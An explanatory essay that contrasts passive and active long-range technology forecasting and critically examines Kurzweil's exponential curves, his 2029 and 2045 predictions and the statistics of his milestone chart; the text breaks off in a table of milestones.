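# Passive and active approaches to long-range technology forecasting, and the critique of Kurzweil's curves

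## What passive and active forecasting mean

Long-range technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies people will have decades from now, and when they will have them. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by a US expert committee, uses "technology forecasting" to mean predicting a technology's invention, timing, performance and speed of spread. "Long-range" has no agreed length. Swett's *Fundamental Theory and Problems Related to Long Range Forecasting* (1968), a study for the US Air Force, settled on about twenty years, but some forecasts that people now debate reach further.

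A passive forecaster treats technology as something to observe, like the weather, and tries to predict what will happen, usually by extending a past trend. An active forecaster treats the future as partly a matter of choice, and so picks an outcome, works out what would produce it, and tries to bring it about. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 guide for NATO's aerospace advisers, Hetman made much the same distinction between foreseeing the course of events and steering the future towards a desirable state.

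Fusion power makes a good example. Fusion is the process that heats the sun: light atomic nuclei join together and release energy. Suppose someone asks both forecasters when it will supply electricity. (The dates that follow are invented.)

The passive forecaster collects data on past experimental fusion reactors and picks a measure of performance, such as the triple product, which is the fuel's density times its temperature times how long it holds its heat. The forecaster plots this measure by year and extends the line until it reaches the level a power station needs. The result is a date, perhaps 2050, and a careful forecaster puts a range around it.

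The active forecaster starts with a goal, such as a fusion plant that feeds the grid in 2045, and works backward. That plant probably needs a working prototype by about 2037. The prototype needs wall materials that survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to breed tritium, the scarce form of hydrogen that most designs burn. Developing both requires test facilities, and construction would have to begin almost at once. The forecast is then 2045, if someone pays for these steps in this order. The US government's 1976 fusion plan had this form, with a different date for each level of spending.

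Both forecasters also have to decide what "arrive" means. Hetman reproduces a list of levels a forecast can target: scientific understanding, a laboratory demonstration, a full-scale prototype, first commercial use, wide adoption, and social consequences. Decades can separate a laboratory demonstration from wide adoption, so two people who seem to disagree about when fusion will arrive may only have picked different levels.

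Passive and active forecasting overlap more than the example suggests. The passive forecaster who predicts 2050 assumes that money and effort will continue roughly as before. Hetman writes that projections in general assume the framework of the past will continue practically unchanged, and that they become conditional statements when forecasters spell out their assumptions. The active forecaster also has to predict. Someone who plans a materials test facility expects it to work, and as Swett puts it, "the forecast is implicit in the plan". The two approaches differ in which facts they hold fixed. For example, a passive forecaster treats the fusion budget as something to predict, while an active forecaster treats it as something to decide.

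### Exploratory and normative forecasting

Forecasters seldom use the terms "passive" and "active". The technical literature uses "exploratory forecasting" for reasoning forward from the present to likely futures, and "normative forecasting" for reasoning back from a goal to the steps it requires. "Normative" here means only that the forecast starts from a goal, such as a better missile or a vaccine, and implies no ethical judgment of that goal.

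The best-known statement of the active attitude predates these names and comes from Dennis Gabor, the physicist who later won a Nobel Prize for holography. He wrote in *Inventing the Future* (1963), "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented." The surrounding passage, which *Invent the Future* (2019) reproduces, is more careful. Gabor argues that reasoning, even with computers, can only map the range of possible futures and their probabilities as they stand today. Tomorrow one of those possibilities will have come true and the map will be different, and inventions keep widening the range, for good or for evil.

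This leaves more room for passive forecasters than it first seems to, because a good one would claim to offer roughly the same thing, a spread of probabilities that needs regular updating.

The popular version of the line, "The best way to predict the future is to invent it", changes Gabor's meaning by presenting invention as a method of prediction. *You can't predict the future by inventing it*, a short rebuttal on the designer Don Norman's website, argues that inventions do change the future but that nobody can foresee their effects several decades on. The rebuttal is aimed at Gabor's own sentence, but it seems to apply better to the popular version, because Gabor begins by denying that the future can be predicted. It does identify a real limit of the active approach, since someone who succeeds in building a fusion plant by 2045 will not thereby know what cheap fusion will do to the world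 by 2080.

According to Hetman's table of classification schemes, the division into exploratory and normative forecasting comes from Erich Jantsch's *Technological forecasting in perspective* (1967), which surveyed the new field for the OECD, the organisation of industrialised countries. In a passage quoted in Shala's *Foresight and Social Epistemology* (2018), Jantsch dates the field's recognition as a management discipline to around 1960, after industry, research institutes and the military had begun to take it up. The terms caught on fast, and within two years Roberts's *Exploratory and normative technological forecasting* (1969) offered a critical appraisal of both kinds.

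Later writers have used different labels. Porter (2010), in *Technology foresight*, replaces "exploratory" with "extrapolative", and describes extrapolative and normative forecasting as being about what "would be" and what "should be". His examples show that the distinction also applies to work that doesn't involve curves on a graph. In 1998 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, began a project called Proteus that produced five scenarios of the world in 2020. In one of them, mutating viruses shrink trade and push governments towards authoritarian rule or chaos. Porter classes Proteus as extrapolative, because the participants wanted to anticipate changes and had no preferred future in mind. He classes a 1980 congressional study of supersonic airliners as mainly normative, because the issue was whether the United States should keep supporting their development,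 though he grants that the study looked at both sides. *Foresight in Organizations* divides approaches into predictive, explorative and normative, which separates what will happen from what might. Predictive and explorative work both count as passive in the sense used here, because the forecaster is an observer in both.

### Predictions, conditional forecasts and plans

The two fusion answers, 2050 and 2045, may be compatible, depending on exactly what each one means.

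Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, define a prediction broadly, as anything that constrains what people expect of the future. They then sort predictions about artificial intelligence into four types, and the types carry over to other technologies:

- Timelines and outcome predictions say what will happen, often with a date. Their example is Alan Turing's forecast about machines that could pass for human in conversation by 2000.
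- Scenarios are conditional forecasts, of the form "if A, then B". If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans are a special case of the conditional forecast, in which A is a course of action and B is its goal. If someone scans a human brain and simulates the scan on a computer, they will have built an AI.
- Issues and metastatements cover obstacles, claims of impossibility, and remarks about the field as a whole.

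When a passive forecaster gives the date 2050 for a technology, they are predicting when it will arrive. An active forecaster who gives 2045 is describing a plan for achieving it by then, without claiming that anyone will carry out the plan.

A little arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Let A be "a government funds the full fusion programme" and B be "a fusion plant supplies the grid by 2045". Suppose that B has a 60% chance if A happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and that A itself has a 20% chance. Then

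P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

A passive forecaster who says 20% and an active forecaster who says 60% can therefore agree about everything, because they are answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to fund the programme needs to know the gap between 60% and 10%, which the 20% alone doesn't show. The 20% is the right figure for someone who has no say over the fusion budget and is deciding whether to build a gas plant that must stay profitable until 2060.

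The timeline is wrong if there is no fusion power by 2050, but the plan's 60% estimate can't be tested unless someone funds the programme. Without funding, the plan's supporters can go on believing the estimate indefinitely.

Armstrong and Sotala's further distinction between causal and non-causal models explains why the active approach demands more knowledge. A causal model lets a forecaster change one of the facts and see how the result changes. A non-causal model extends a trend without including what drives it. Their example of a non-causal model is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which they call highly successful. A forecaster who has only the trend line can predict when it will reach some level, but not what doubling the funding would do. The active forecaster has to know what influences what, and a confident mistake about that may well produce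 a less accurate date than extending the trend would.

A third kind of inquiry is working out what the laws of physics allow, which doesn't predict when a technology will arrive. For example, the sun is proof that fusion is possible, but it can't be used to predict when anyone will sell electricity from fusion.

### The curves and their axes

Most passive forecasts extend a curve, so their predictions depend a good deal on which curve the forecaster chooses. The table below shows four kinds of growth that all start at 1 and reach about 2 after one step. A step could be a year or a decade, and ^ means "to the power of".

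| Step (t) | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | 31.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | a number of 308 digits | 506 |

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step, as in y = 1 + t, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. The general form of exponential growth is y = a × (1 + r)^t, where a is the starting value and r is the growth rate per step. The table uses a = 1 and r = 100%, which gives y = 2^t.

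In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. The table uses y = 2^(2^t − 1), which doubles once during the first step, twice during the second, four times during the third and eight times during the fourth. Any forecast built on such a curve quickly reaches absurd values, so it matters a lot whether the data support it.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K. The formula in the table is y = K / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t)), with K = 1,000. At any moment the growth rate equals the starting rate times the share of the ceiling still unfilled, 1 − y/K. Near the bottom that share is almost 1, so the curve is close to an exponential. Halfway up, the rate has halved, and near the top growth almost stops. The graph looks like a stretched S, so it is also called an S-curve.

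Forecasters would struggle to tell the exponential and logistic columns apart early on. After five steps they differ by 3%, which could easily be within ordinary measurement error. After ten steps the exponential is twice the logistic, and after fourteen the exponential is 16,384 and the logistic 943. Anyone who extends an exponential therefore has to consider what might stop it, as LessWrong, an online forum with its own reference pages, advises in its entry on technological forecasting.

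Forecasters usually draw these curves on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts. The gap from 1 to 10 is therefore as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. With a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis, exponential growth becomes a straight line, because log y = log a + t × log(1 + r). Linear growth flattens over time, while double exponential growth still curves upwards. Logistic growth starts out straight and then bends towards the horizontal.

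A straight line on a logarithmic chart appeals to forecasters largely because it is easy to extend, but it hides how much a small error in slope changes the forecast. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about the doubling time, which one puts at 2 years and the other at 2.5. Over twenty years, the first expects growth by a factor of 1,024 and the second by a factor of 256. The first expects growth to reach a factor of 1,024 in 20 years, and the second expects it in 25. Their forecasts differ fourfold in the level but only by five years in the date, so if growth really is exponential, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the level at a given date and still be roughly right about when growth will reach a given level.

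A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line with slope k on this plot represents a power law, y = a × x^k, because log y = log a + k × log x. For example, squares with sides of 1, 10 and 100 have areas of 1, 100 and 10,000, which fall on a straight line with slope 2.

When the horizontal axis of such a plot shows time before the present, the stretch from one to ten years ago is as wide as the stretch from one billion to ten billion years ago. The present, at zero years ago, cannot appear on the axis. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects exponential progress to transform human life around 2045, has a well-known chart of milestones with axes of this sort.

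### Where the positions part

Kurzweil thinks technological trends are regular enough to predict the dates of events decades ahead. His critics doubt that his data support this, because a different choice of events might have given a different line, and growth that looks exponential might be the lower part of an S-curve. Other forecasters also extrapolate trends but insist on measuring the errors of similar past extrapolations, so that they can give each date an error range. Porter is more pessimistic and warns that trend analyses become "very unreliable" over the long term. If that is true even for technologies with the most regular trends, passive forecasting is of little use beyond about fifteen years.

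People also disagree about what a forecast is for. The National Research Council's committee holds that a forecast succeeds if its users make better decisions than they would have without it, and that accuracy is desirable but not strictly necessary. Someone who only wants to know what is coming will find that standard strange, though it may seem obvious to someone who plans to act on the forecast.

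The case for the active approach also depends on how far a decision to spend money or organise a programme moves the date, which no curve shows. A passive forecaster loses little accuracy by ignoring a determined effort that would bring fusion forward by two years, but if the effort would bring it forward by thirty, the date on the extended curve mostly reflects a choice that somebody has yet to make.

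## Kurzweil's case for extrapolating exponential trends

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts from a mistake he thinks almost every forecaster makes, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. People notice how much has changed in the last few years and expect the same amount of change each year to come. The mistake is easy to make because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

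His best example is probably the human genome. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, describes biochemists who in 1990 doubted that anyone could sequence the whole genome in fifteen years. They had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At that pace the job would take 10,000 years, and even with reasonable improvements they expected a century or more. But if output doubles every year, the share finished after n years is (2^n − 1)/10,000, which is only about 1% after seven years, about halfway through the schedule, yet passes 100% during the fourteenth. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

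Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to progress as a whole, where it is weaker, mainly because progress, unlike sequenced DNA, has no unit of measurement. At a debate on nanotechnology, a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a hundred years at today's pace, but he thinks the pace doubles every decade, so he expected it to take 25. He seems to apply the pace reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which makes the first decade worth 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the next five years another 40. Continuing this calculation for a century gives 20,460 years, which is presumably the source of his claim that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress. Smooth doubling would give roughly 15,000.

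He also warns against overcorrecting. In the late 1990s investors noticed that internet use was growing exponentially and bid up share prices as if the growth would be instantaneous. According to Kurzweil, internet adoption continued smoothly through the boom and the crash.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil uses his law of accelerating returns to explain why progress should be exponential. Engineers use each generation of tools to design the next. Better tools speed up the design work, so the following generation arrives sooner or improves by more. Kurzweil sees the same feedback in biological evolution and treats technology as its continuation. He supports this with a chart of milestones going back to the origin of life, though its data are much looser than his data on computers.

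A second feedback loop is financial. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. In the 1940s, the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects. By 2005, Kurzweil notes, it took in more than a trillion dollars a year and had correspondingly large research budgets.

The 2001 essay turns both loops into a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The first loop has two assumptions:

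- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = a × W.
- Computers help people learn, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = b × V.

Together they give dW/dt = a × b × W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth, and computing power grows with it. For the second loop, let N be spending on computers, and suppose that it grows exponentially too. Then dW/dt = a × b × N × W, and the solution is a double exponential. (The solution that Kurzweil prints simplifies to a constant raised to the power of t², which is slower than that. It looks like a slip in the algebra, and the curve he fits to his data is a true double exponential.)

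The model shows that feedback can produce exponential growth, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that discoveries get harder to make, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power. Then W eventually grows only as the square of time, which flattens on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil thinks his own version is conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. That may be right, but it is an empirical question. The money loop is also limited, since spending on computers can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

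### Five kinds of hardware on one curve

The evidence Kurzweil relies on most is the price of computing. He took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted the speed that $1,000 bought in each, after inflation. This is a broader measure than Moore's law, which counts only the transistors on a chip, because it also captures better designs, such as processors that work on several instructions at once. Five kinds of hardware follow one another on Kurzweil's chart:

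- electromechanical calculators, like those the US Census used in 1890
- relays, which are electrically operated switches, in machines of the Second World War
- vacuum tubes, as in the computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election
- separate transistors, in the machines used for the first space launches
- integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip.

Moore's law describes only the last of these.

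Each kind of hardware improves quickly for a while and then reaches its own limit, so its growth follows an S-curve. Kurzweil gives the example of vacuum tubes in *celebrating* (2020), a reissue of short essays for the anniversary of the 2005 book. Engineers kept shrinking the tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep the vacuum. Transistors work on a different principle, so that limit didn't apply to them. In Kurzweil's account, a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, and the series of S-curves adds up to a much longer exponential.

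By 2001 computing had moved to a new technology four times. Kurzweil expected the fifth transition to be from flat chips to three-dimensional circuits, possibly made from carbon nanotubes, and he thought Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest. Four transitions are weak evidence for a general law. Critics who raise the S-curve objection can accept all four and still ask why the next should arrive on time.

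The long history does weaken one rival explanation. Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, thought Moore's law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals", which chipmakers met because they were all aiming for them. This could well partly explain the trend in chips, but it can't explain the earlier part of the curve, because nobody building tabulating machines in 1890 was aiming for a doubling time.

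In 2001 Kurzweil also believed that the growth was speeding up. By his count, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. His later figures look more like a plain exponential. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. He also gives a factor of 1.6 trillion since 1959, or one doubling every nineteen months. His new chart, covering 1939 to 2023, shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

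The doubling continued at nearly the same pace for sixty years, and a forecaster who ignored it would have made poor predictions. There is much less evidence for the claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

### Why the total may be easier to predict than its parts

Kurzweil doesn't claim to know who will invent what. He writes in the 2001 essay that every point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he finds it remarkable that a process so chaotic produces such smooth trends.

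His explanation is mainly economic. Progress consists of millions of small advances, which people make because they pay. He had seen this at his own speech recognition company, where each slightly better version of the software sold more. The previous version fetched perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company couldn't even give away the one before that. The three main surviving competitors stayed very close in quality, and others that fell behind went out of business. So the pressure to improve was constant, even though nobody could say where the next improvement would come from.

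Similarly, an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Kurzweil's curve has a further advantage, because the 2024 version plots the best price-performance that anyone has achieved. If one company's design fails, the chart shows a rival's machine instead of the failure.

The years since 2001 give this argument some support. Kurzweil had expected Moore's law to be dead by 2019, but in his 2024 book he still describes the transistor's successor as a future technology. Computing kept getting cheaper anyway. He predicted the change of hardware too early, and his forecast of total growth was closer but still too high. The formula in his 2001 essay implies growth of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times what he now reports. Because the curve is so steep, that gap amounts to a delay of about six years.

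The insurance comparison also suggests how the argument could fail. Fires in different towns are mostly independent, but every chipmaker faces the same physics. If they all reach a limit at once, no rival can make up for the lost progress.

It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond computers. In 2001 Kurzweil said that the law applies to "all of technology". The *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, though broadly sympathetic to his view of the future, says that he seems to have cherry-picked his examples and leaves out technologies that broke the pattern. A commenter on the review points out that the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976. By 2024 Kurzweil had narrowed the law to "information technologies like computing". This version seems much easier to defend, and the aircraft record doesn't count against it. But it doesn't cover medicine or manufacturing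 unless they start to behave like information technologies. Kurzweil expects them to, though a sceptic need not accept this.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2029

Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. Kurzweil gets the date by estimating when the hardware will be ready and then allowing some time for the software.

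For the hardware, he first needs a figure for the brain. Kurzweil assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

He then needs a curve. The one he fitted to his twentieth-century machines is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

In 2000 this gives about 2.5 billion, and it reaches 2 × 10^16 late in 2023. Kurzweil's published date is "around the year 2023".

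Kurzweil's brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. He argues that even an error that large would move the date by only a few years, and he is right for the near dates. The table starts from his figure for 2000 and compares his formula with two steady doubling times.

| What $1,000 has to buy (calculations per second) | Kurzweil's 2001 formula | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 16 months |
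|---|---|---|---|
| One brain (2 × 10^16) | 2023 | 2022 | 2030 |
| One brain, if it needs 100 times as much (2 × 10^18) | 2029 | 2029 | 2039 |
| Ten billion brains (2 × 10^26) | 2049 | 2056 | 2074 |

The forecast dates depend more on the assumed growth rate than on the estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Lengthening the doubling time from twelve months to sixteen delays the first date by eight years and the last by eighteen.

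Kurzweil acknowledges that matching the brain's raw speed doesn't produce intelligence, and he calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In the 2005 book he expected supercomputers to have the necessary hardware by 2010 and personal computers to have it by about 2020. He expected software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade.

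The software date has a weaker basis than the hardware dates. The research group AI Impacts went through the book's argument page by page in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found that Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and so was the size of the databases holding them. Working models followed soon after the data, so he took the understanding of the brain to be growing exponentially as well, though a database can double in size without anyone understanding the brain twice as well. AI Impacts objects that this argument makes software progress fast in some sense, but Kurzweil never measures that progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware.

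Kurzweil's later account of AI makes the link between hardware and software look stronger than it did in 2005, though for a different reason. Artificial neural networks are programs that learn from examples, using simple connected units loosely modelled on neurons. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil recounts that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one, suggested in 1964 that stacking many layers of units would overcome its weaknesses. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea, and for decades such networks needed more computing power and data than anyone had. Between 1969 and 2016, computing power per dollar grew about 2.8 billion times, and networks of a hundred layers became practical. In this case, cheaper hardware turned an old idea into working software without anyone first having to copy the brain in detail.

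In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil considered reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling route to machine intelligence, but he also described training neural networks to understand language and then having them read all the world's literature.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2045

For the Singularity, Kurzweil compares machines with the whole of humanity. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the argument runs as follows:

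1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. By 2030 the world will spend at least $10^12 a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
3. Each year's new hardware will therefore add at least 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second.
4. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26. A year's new hardware will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains today.
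6. Machines will also use their capacity better than people do, because they are more accurate and can always run at their peak.

Kurzweil judges that the early 2030s won't yet change human intelligence deeply enough to count as the Singularity, and that the mid-2040s will.

AI Impacts finds several gaps in this argument. Kurzweil compares the hardware made in one year, which is a flow, with all existing brains, which are a stock. He should have compared the brains with all the machines in use. If production doubles every year, all the hardware ever made adds up to about twice the latest year's output (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), so the mistake changes the result by only about one doubling. The sixth step is less rigorous, since machines can have some advantages over brains without being better overall.

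The choice of threshold is a more serious problem. AI Impacts asks why the Singularity should wait until the machines built in a single year are a billion times as powerful as humanity, when matching humanity in the early 2030s already sounds disruptive enough. The curve can show when computing will reach a given level, but not which level transforms human life. AI Impacts suggests that the billionfold threshold might make sense as an upper bound, by which something drastic should surely have happened. The prediction would then be that the Singularity happens by 2045, which is easier to defend but less informative than a specific date.

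In 2024, Kurzweil still gave 2045 as his date, but he now describes it as the year by which people will have expanded their minds millions of times over by connecting them to computers. That is a different quantity from the world's yearly output of hardware, and it would be surprising if both led to the same year.

The predicted dates also require faster growth than Kurzweil reports. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings, so if the two dates are 2032 and 2045, each doubling has to take about five months. AI Impacts' range for the third step goes up to 10^29, which would mean $1,000 buying 10^20 in the early 2030s. Even then, each doubling would have to take about eight months. At the sixteen months per doubling that Kurzweil now reports, computing would reach the level predicted for the mid-2040s between 2059 and 2072.

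This means that the 2045 date depends on growth that keeps speeding up, which is the part of the curve with the least support. It doesn't show that the date is wrong, because the threshold was already partly a matter of judgment.

### Kahn's defence of simple extrapolation

Kurzweil thinks a forecast often shouldn't be discounted just because the people who build the technology find it absurd. In the 2005 book he describes "scientist's pessimism", the tendency of researchers to see every difficulty in front of them and forget that they will have much better tools in a few years. Even pioneers can fall into it. Tucker, in *The Singularity and Human Destiny* (2006), quotes John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, as saying in 1949 that computers seemed to have reached their limits, though von Neumann added that such statements "tend to sound pretty silly in five years".

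Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who died in 1983, had already reached a similar view without relying on a law of accelerating returns. In an essay on the website of the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped found, Kahn names two basic methods for studying the future: simply extrapolating current trends and using historical examples. He says it is "a matter of record" that journalists and social commentators have often used simple extrapolation to predict the future better than highly skilled scientists and engineers.

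Kahn gives no cases or counts, so this is little more than testimony, but his explanation is persuasive. Innovation is the hardest thing for experts to allow for, because if they knew how people would do something in the future, they would do it that way now. An expert who can't see a way past an obstacle may therefore conclude that there isn't one, and that anyone more hopeful has overlooked the difficulties. A trend line avoids this error because it reflects the rate at which people got past earlier obstacles that looked just as bad.

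Kahn was more cautious than Kurzweil about how long trends last. He expected both world population and the world economy to grow roughly exponentially for a time and then level off, mostly because billions of people would choose to have fewer children and eventually to work less hard. He thought it essential to understand when and why a curve will turn. He compared forecasters to stock market analysts, some of whom study only the pattern of prices while others study the companies behind them. Kurzweil does some of both, since he has a theory of what drives the curve, but he gets his dates by extending the curve.

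Kahn also worries about which baseline to extrapolate from. If a country's economy has grown by 2% a year for a long time but by 6% a year for the last decade, extending the first rate for thirty years would make it 1.8 times as large, while extending the second would make it 5.7 times as large. We can't tell from the data which rate to extend, because that depends on whether the last decade was a temporary spurt or a lasting change. Kurzweil faced a similar choice in 2001, when computing per dollar seemed to be doubling every year after decades of slower growth. He treated the speed-up as part of the trend and extended that too.

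## Statistical objections to Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil's chart of milestones, "Countdown to Singularity", plots events that somebody judged to be important, rather than a measurable quantity, as his curve for the price of computing does. Critics therefore want to know who chose the events and how.

Each point on the chart is one event. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its vertical position shows the number of years until the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic. The list runs from the origin of life to the personal computer and includes the Cambrian explosion (when most of the main animal body plans appeared), the first mammals, spoken language, agriculture, writing and printing. By Kurzweil's dates, complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the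 personal computer. The points in between fall close to a straight line.

Kurzweil takes the line as evidence of continual acceleration. He anticipated the complaint that he had picked the events himself, so his second chart combines fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". Because the lists disagree about dates, the points scatter more, but they follow the same slope. A third chart uses 28 "canonical milestones", which the physicist Theodore Modis produced by grouping similar events from different lists. Kurzweil concludes that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events".

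### Modis on his own data

Modis, who had compiled the lists of milestones, thought Kurzweil had misused them. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), a journal review of Kurzweil's book, describes how weak some of the lists were. Modis had tried to keep the fourteen lists independent, without much success. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, gave him a list with no dates, so Modis supplied them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. He admits that the other twelve lists heavily influenced both. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online and that has since disappeared. Only Sagan's list came with dates and covered the whole span from the Big Bang to the internet. Most of the others came from specialists covering their own periods, which gives some stretches of history more weight than others.

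Kurzweil took his fifteenth list from a later article by Modis, and it is an average of thirteen of the other fourteen. It therefore contains no new evidence. It can only add points near the middle of the existing ones, which makes the trend look firmer than it is.

Modis accuses Kurzweil of boasting about fifteen "independent" sources. That is slightly unfair, since the book only calls the lists "different", but Kurzweil does use them to show that his own selection doesn't matter, and they can't show that unless they are largely independent. (Modis also admits that he gave up on the book around page 150. The milestone charts come well before that.)

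These faults probably don't explain the straight line, though. If Kurzweil dropped the three doubtful lists, he would still have twelve, and they would presumably slope the same way. Wrong dates hardly matter either, because the chart covers such a wide range. For example, Modis originally dated the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago, and in his latest work he dates it to 700,000 years ago. A correction of that size moves a point by about 3% of the chart's width.

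A more serious worry is that the list-makers may all share the same idea of what counts as an event. They were educated people of the late twentieth century who had probably read many of the same books, and this dependence is very hard to remove. For *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates in search of new input. Four scientists each suggested one or two additions after seeing the existing list. ChatGPT, which learned from much the same books, supplied another 25 milestones that Modis checked and edited.

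### Choosing the points

Years before the 2005 book, the computer scientist Lanier (2000) asked in *Postscript Re* whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. He showed how easily a pessimist could choose points to reach a different conclusion, by listing Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and extrapolating to the end of space exploration.

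Lanier's other example runs through American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. The intervals shrink, and the series seems to approach a Singularity in about 1969, when Lanier was nine. He recalls that people did feel something like that coming and were depressed when it didn't arrive.

Kurzweil's list also mixes different kinds of events. A post on the science blogging site Science 2.0 points out that a list which moves from cosmic events to biological ones, then to social ones and finally to inventions is bound to show acceleration, because inventions happen faster than galaxies form. A list of only one kind of event could show a quite different trend. For example, someone who counted only new animal body plans would find most of them bunched around half a billion years ago and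 would conclude that evolution had slowed down.

### Drum's extension of the line

Kevin Drum, a political blogger, believed Kurzweil's main thesis about machine intelligence but noticed that the line on the chart stopped about thirty years before the present. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He asked why, at that rate, the Singularity was still forty years away.

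Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a log-log plot. A forecaster may extend an exponential trend on an ordinary time axis, after checking that nothing will stop the growth, but an axis that shows the logarithm of years before the present can't go into the future. He meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly repeated Drum's point, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He referred Kelly to a different chart in the book, which has an ordinary time axis and shows how long successive communication technologies took to reach mass use.

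Kurzweil is right about the axis, but this doesn't quite answer Drum, who extended the line only to the month before he was writing. If the line describes how often major events occur, it should hold for 1975 to 2005 as well as for the decades before. Nobody could name a major invention for every week of 2005, so either the pattern broke down just where the chart ended or it had never described the pace of events. Kurzweil also concedes in his reply that the chart can't be extended. It therefore can't be used to predict when anything will happen, and he has to get the date 2045 from his computing curves alone.

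Kurzweil couldn't fix the chart by replotting the milestones on an ordinary time axis, because they don't form an exponential trend. In an exponential trend, the gap between events halves every fixed number of years. On Kurzweil's list, the gap halves roughly once per milestone, so each halving took billions of years at first and decades by the end.

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, avoided this problem by using each milestone's number instead of its date. An exponential fitted to that series predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, but he saw none comparable to the internet or nuclear energy. He has since decided that the arrival of AI in 2023 counts as one. That seems reasonable, but it means the test of the trend depends on one person's opinion of what is important.

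### How a straight line can come from any history

Suppose someone has to represent the past with 28 events, and spreads them evenly along a logarithmic scale from ten billion years ago to ten years ago. The ages fall by a factor of a billion in 27 equal steps, so each step divides the age by

(10^10 / 10)^(1/27) = 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15.

If one event has age A, the next has age A/2.15, and the gap between them is

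A − A/2.15 ≈ 0.54 × A.

Every gap is therefore about 54% of the age. Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log(A) + log(0.54), which is a straight line on the chart. The calculation doesn't depend on what the events were or how fast anything was changing.

Modis's 28 canonical milestones come surprisingly close to this. The table lists eight of them, with ages counted back from 2000. Some of the dates look odd because each is an average over a cluster of events.

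| Milestone | Age (years) | Actual gap to the next | Gap if evenly spaced (about 54% of the age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4.0 billion | 1.9 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 230 million |
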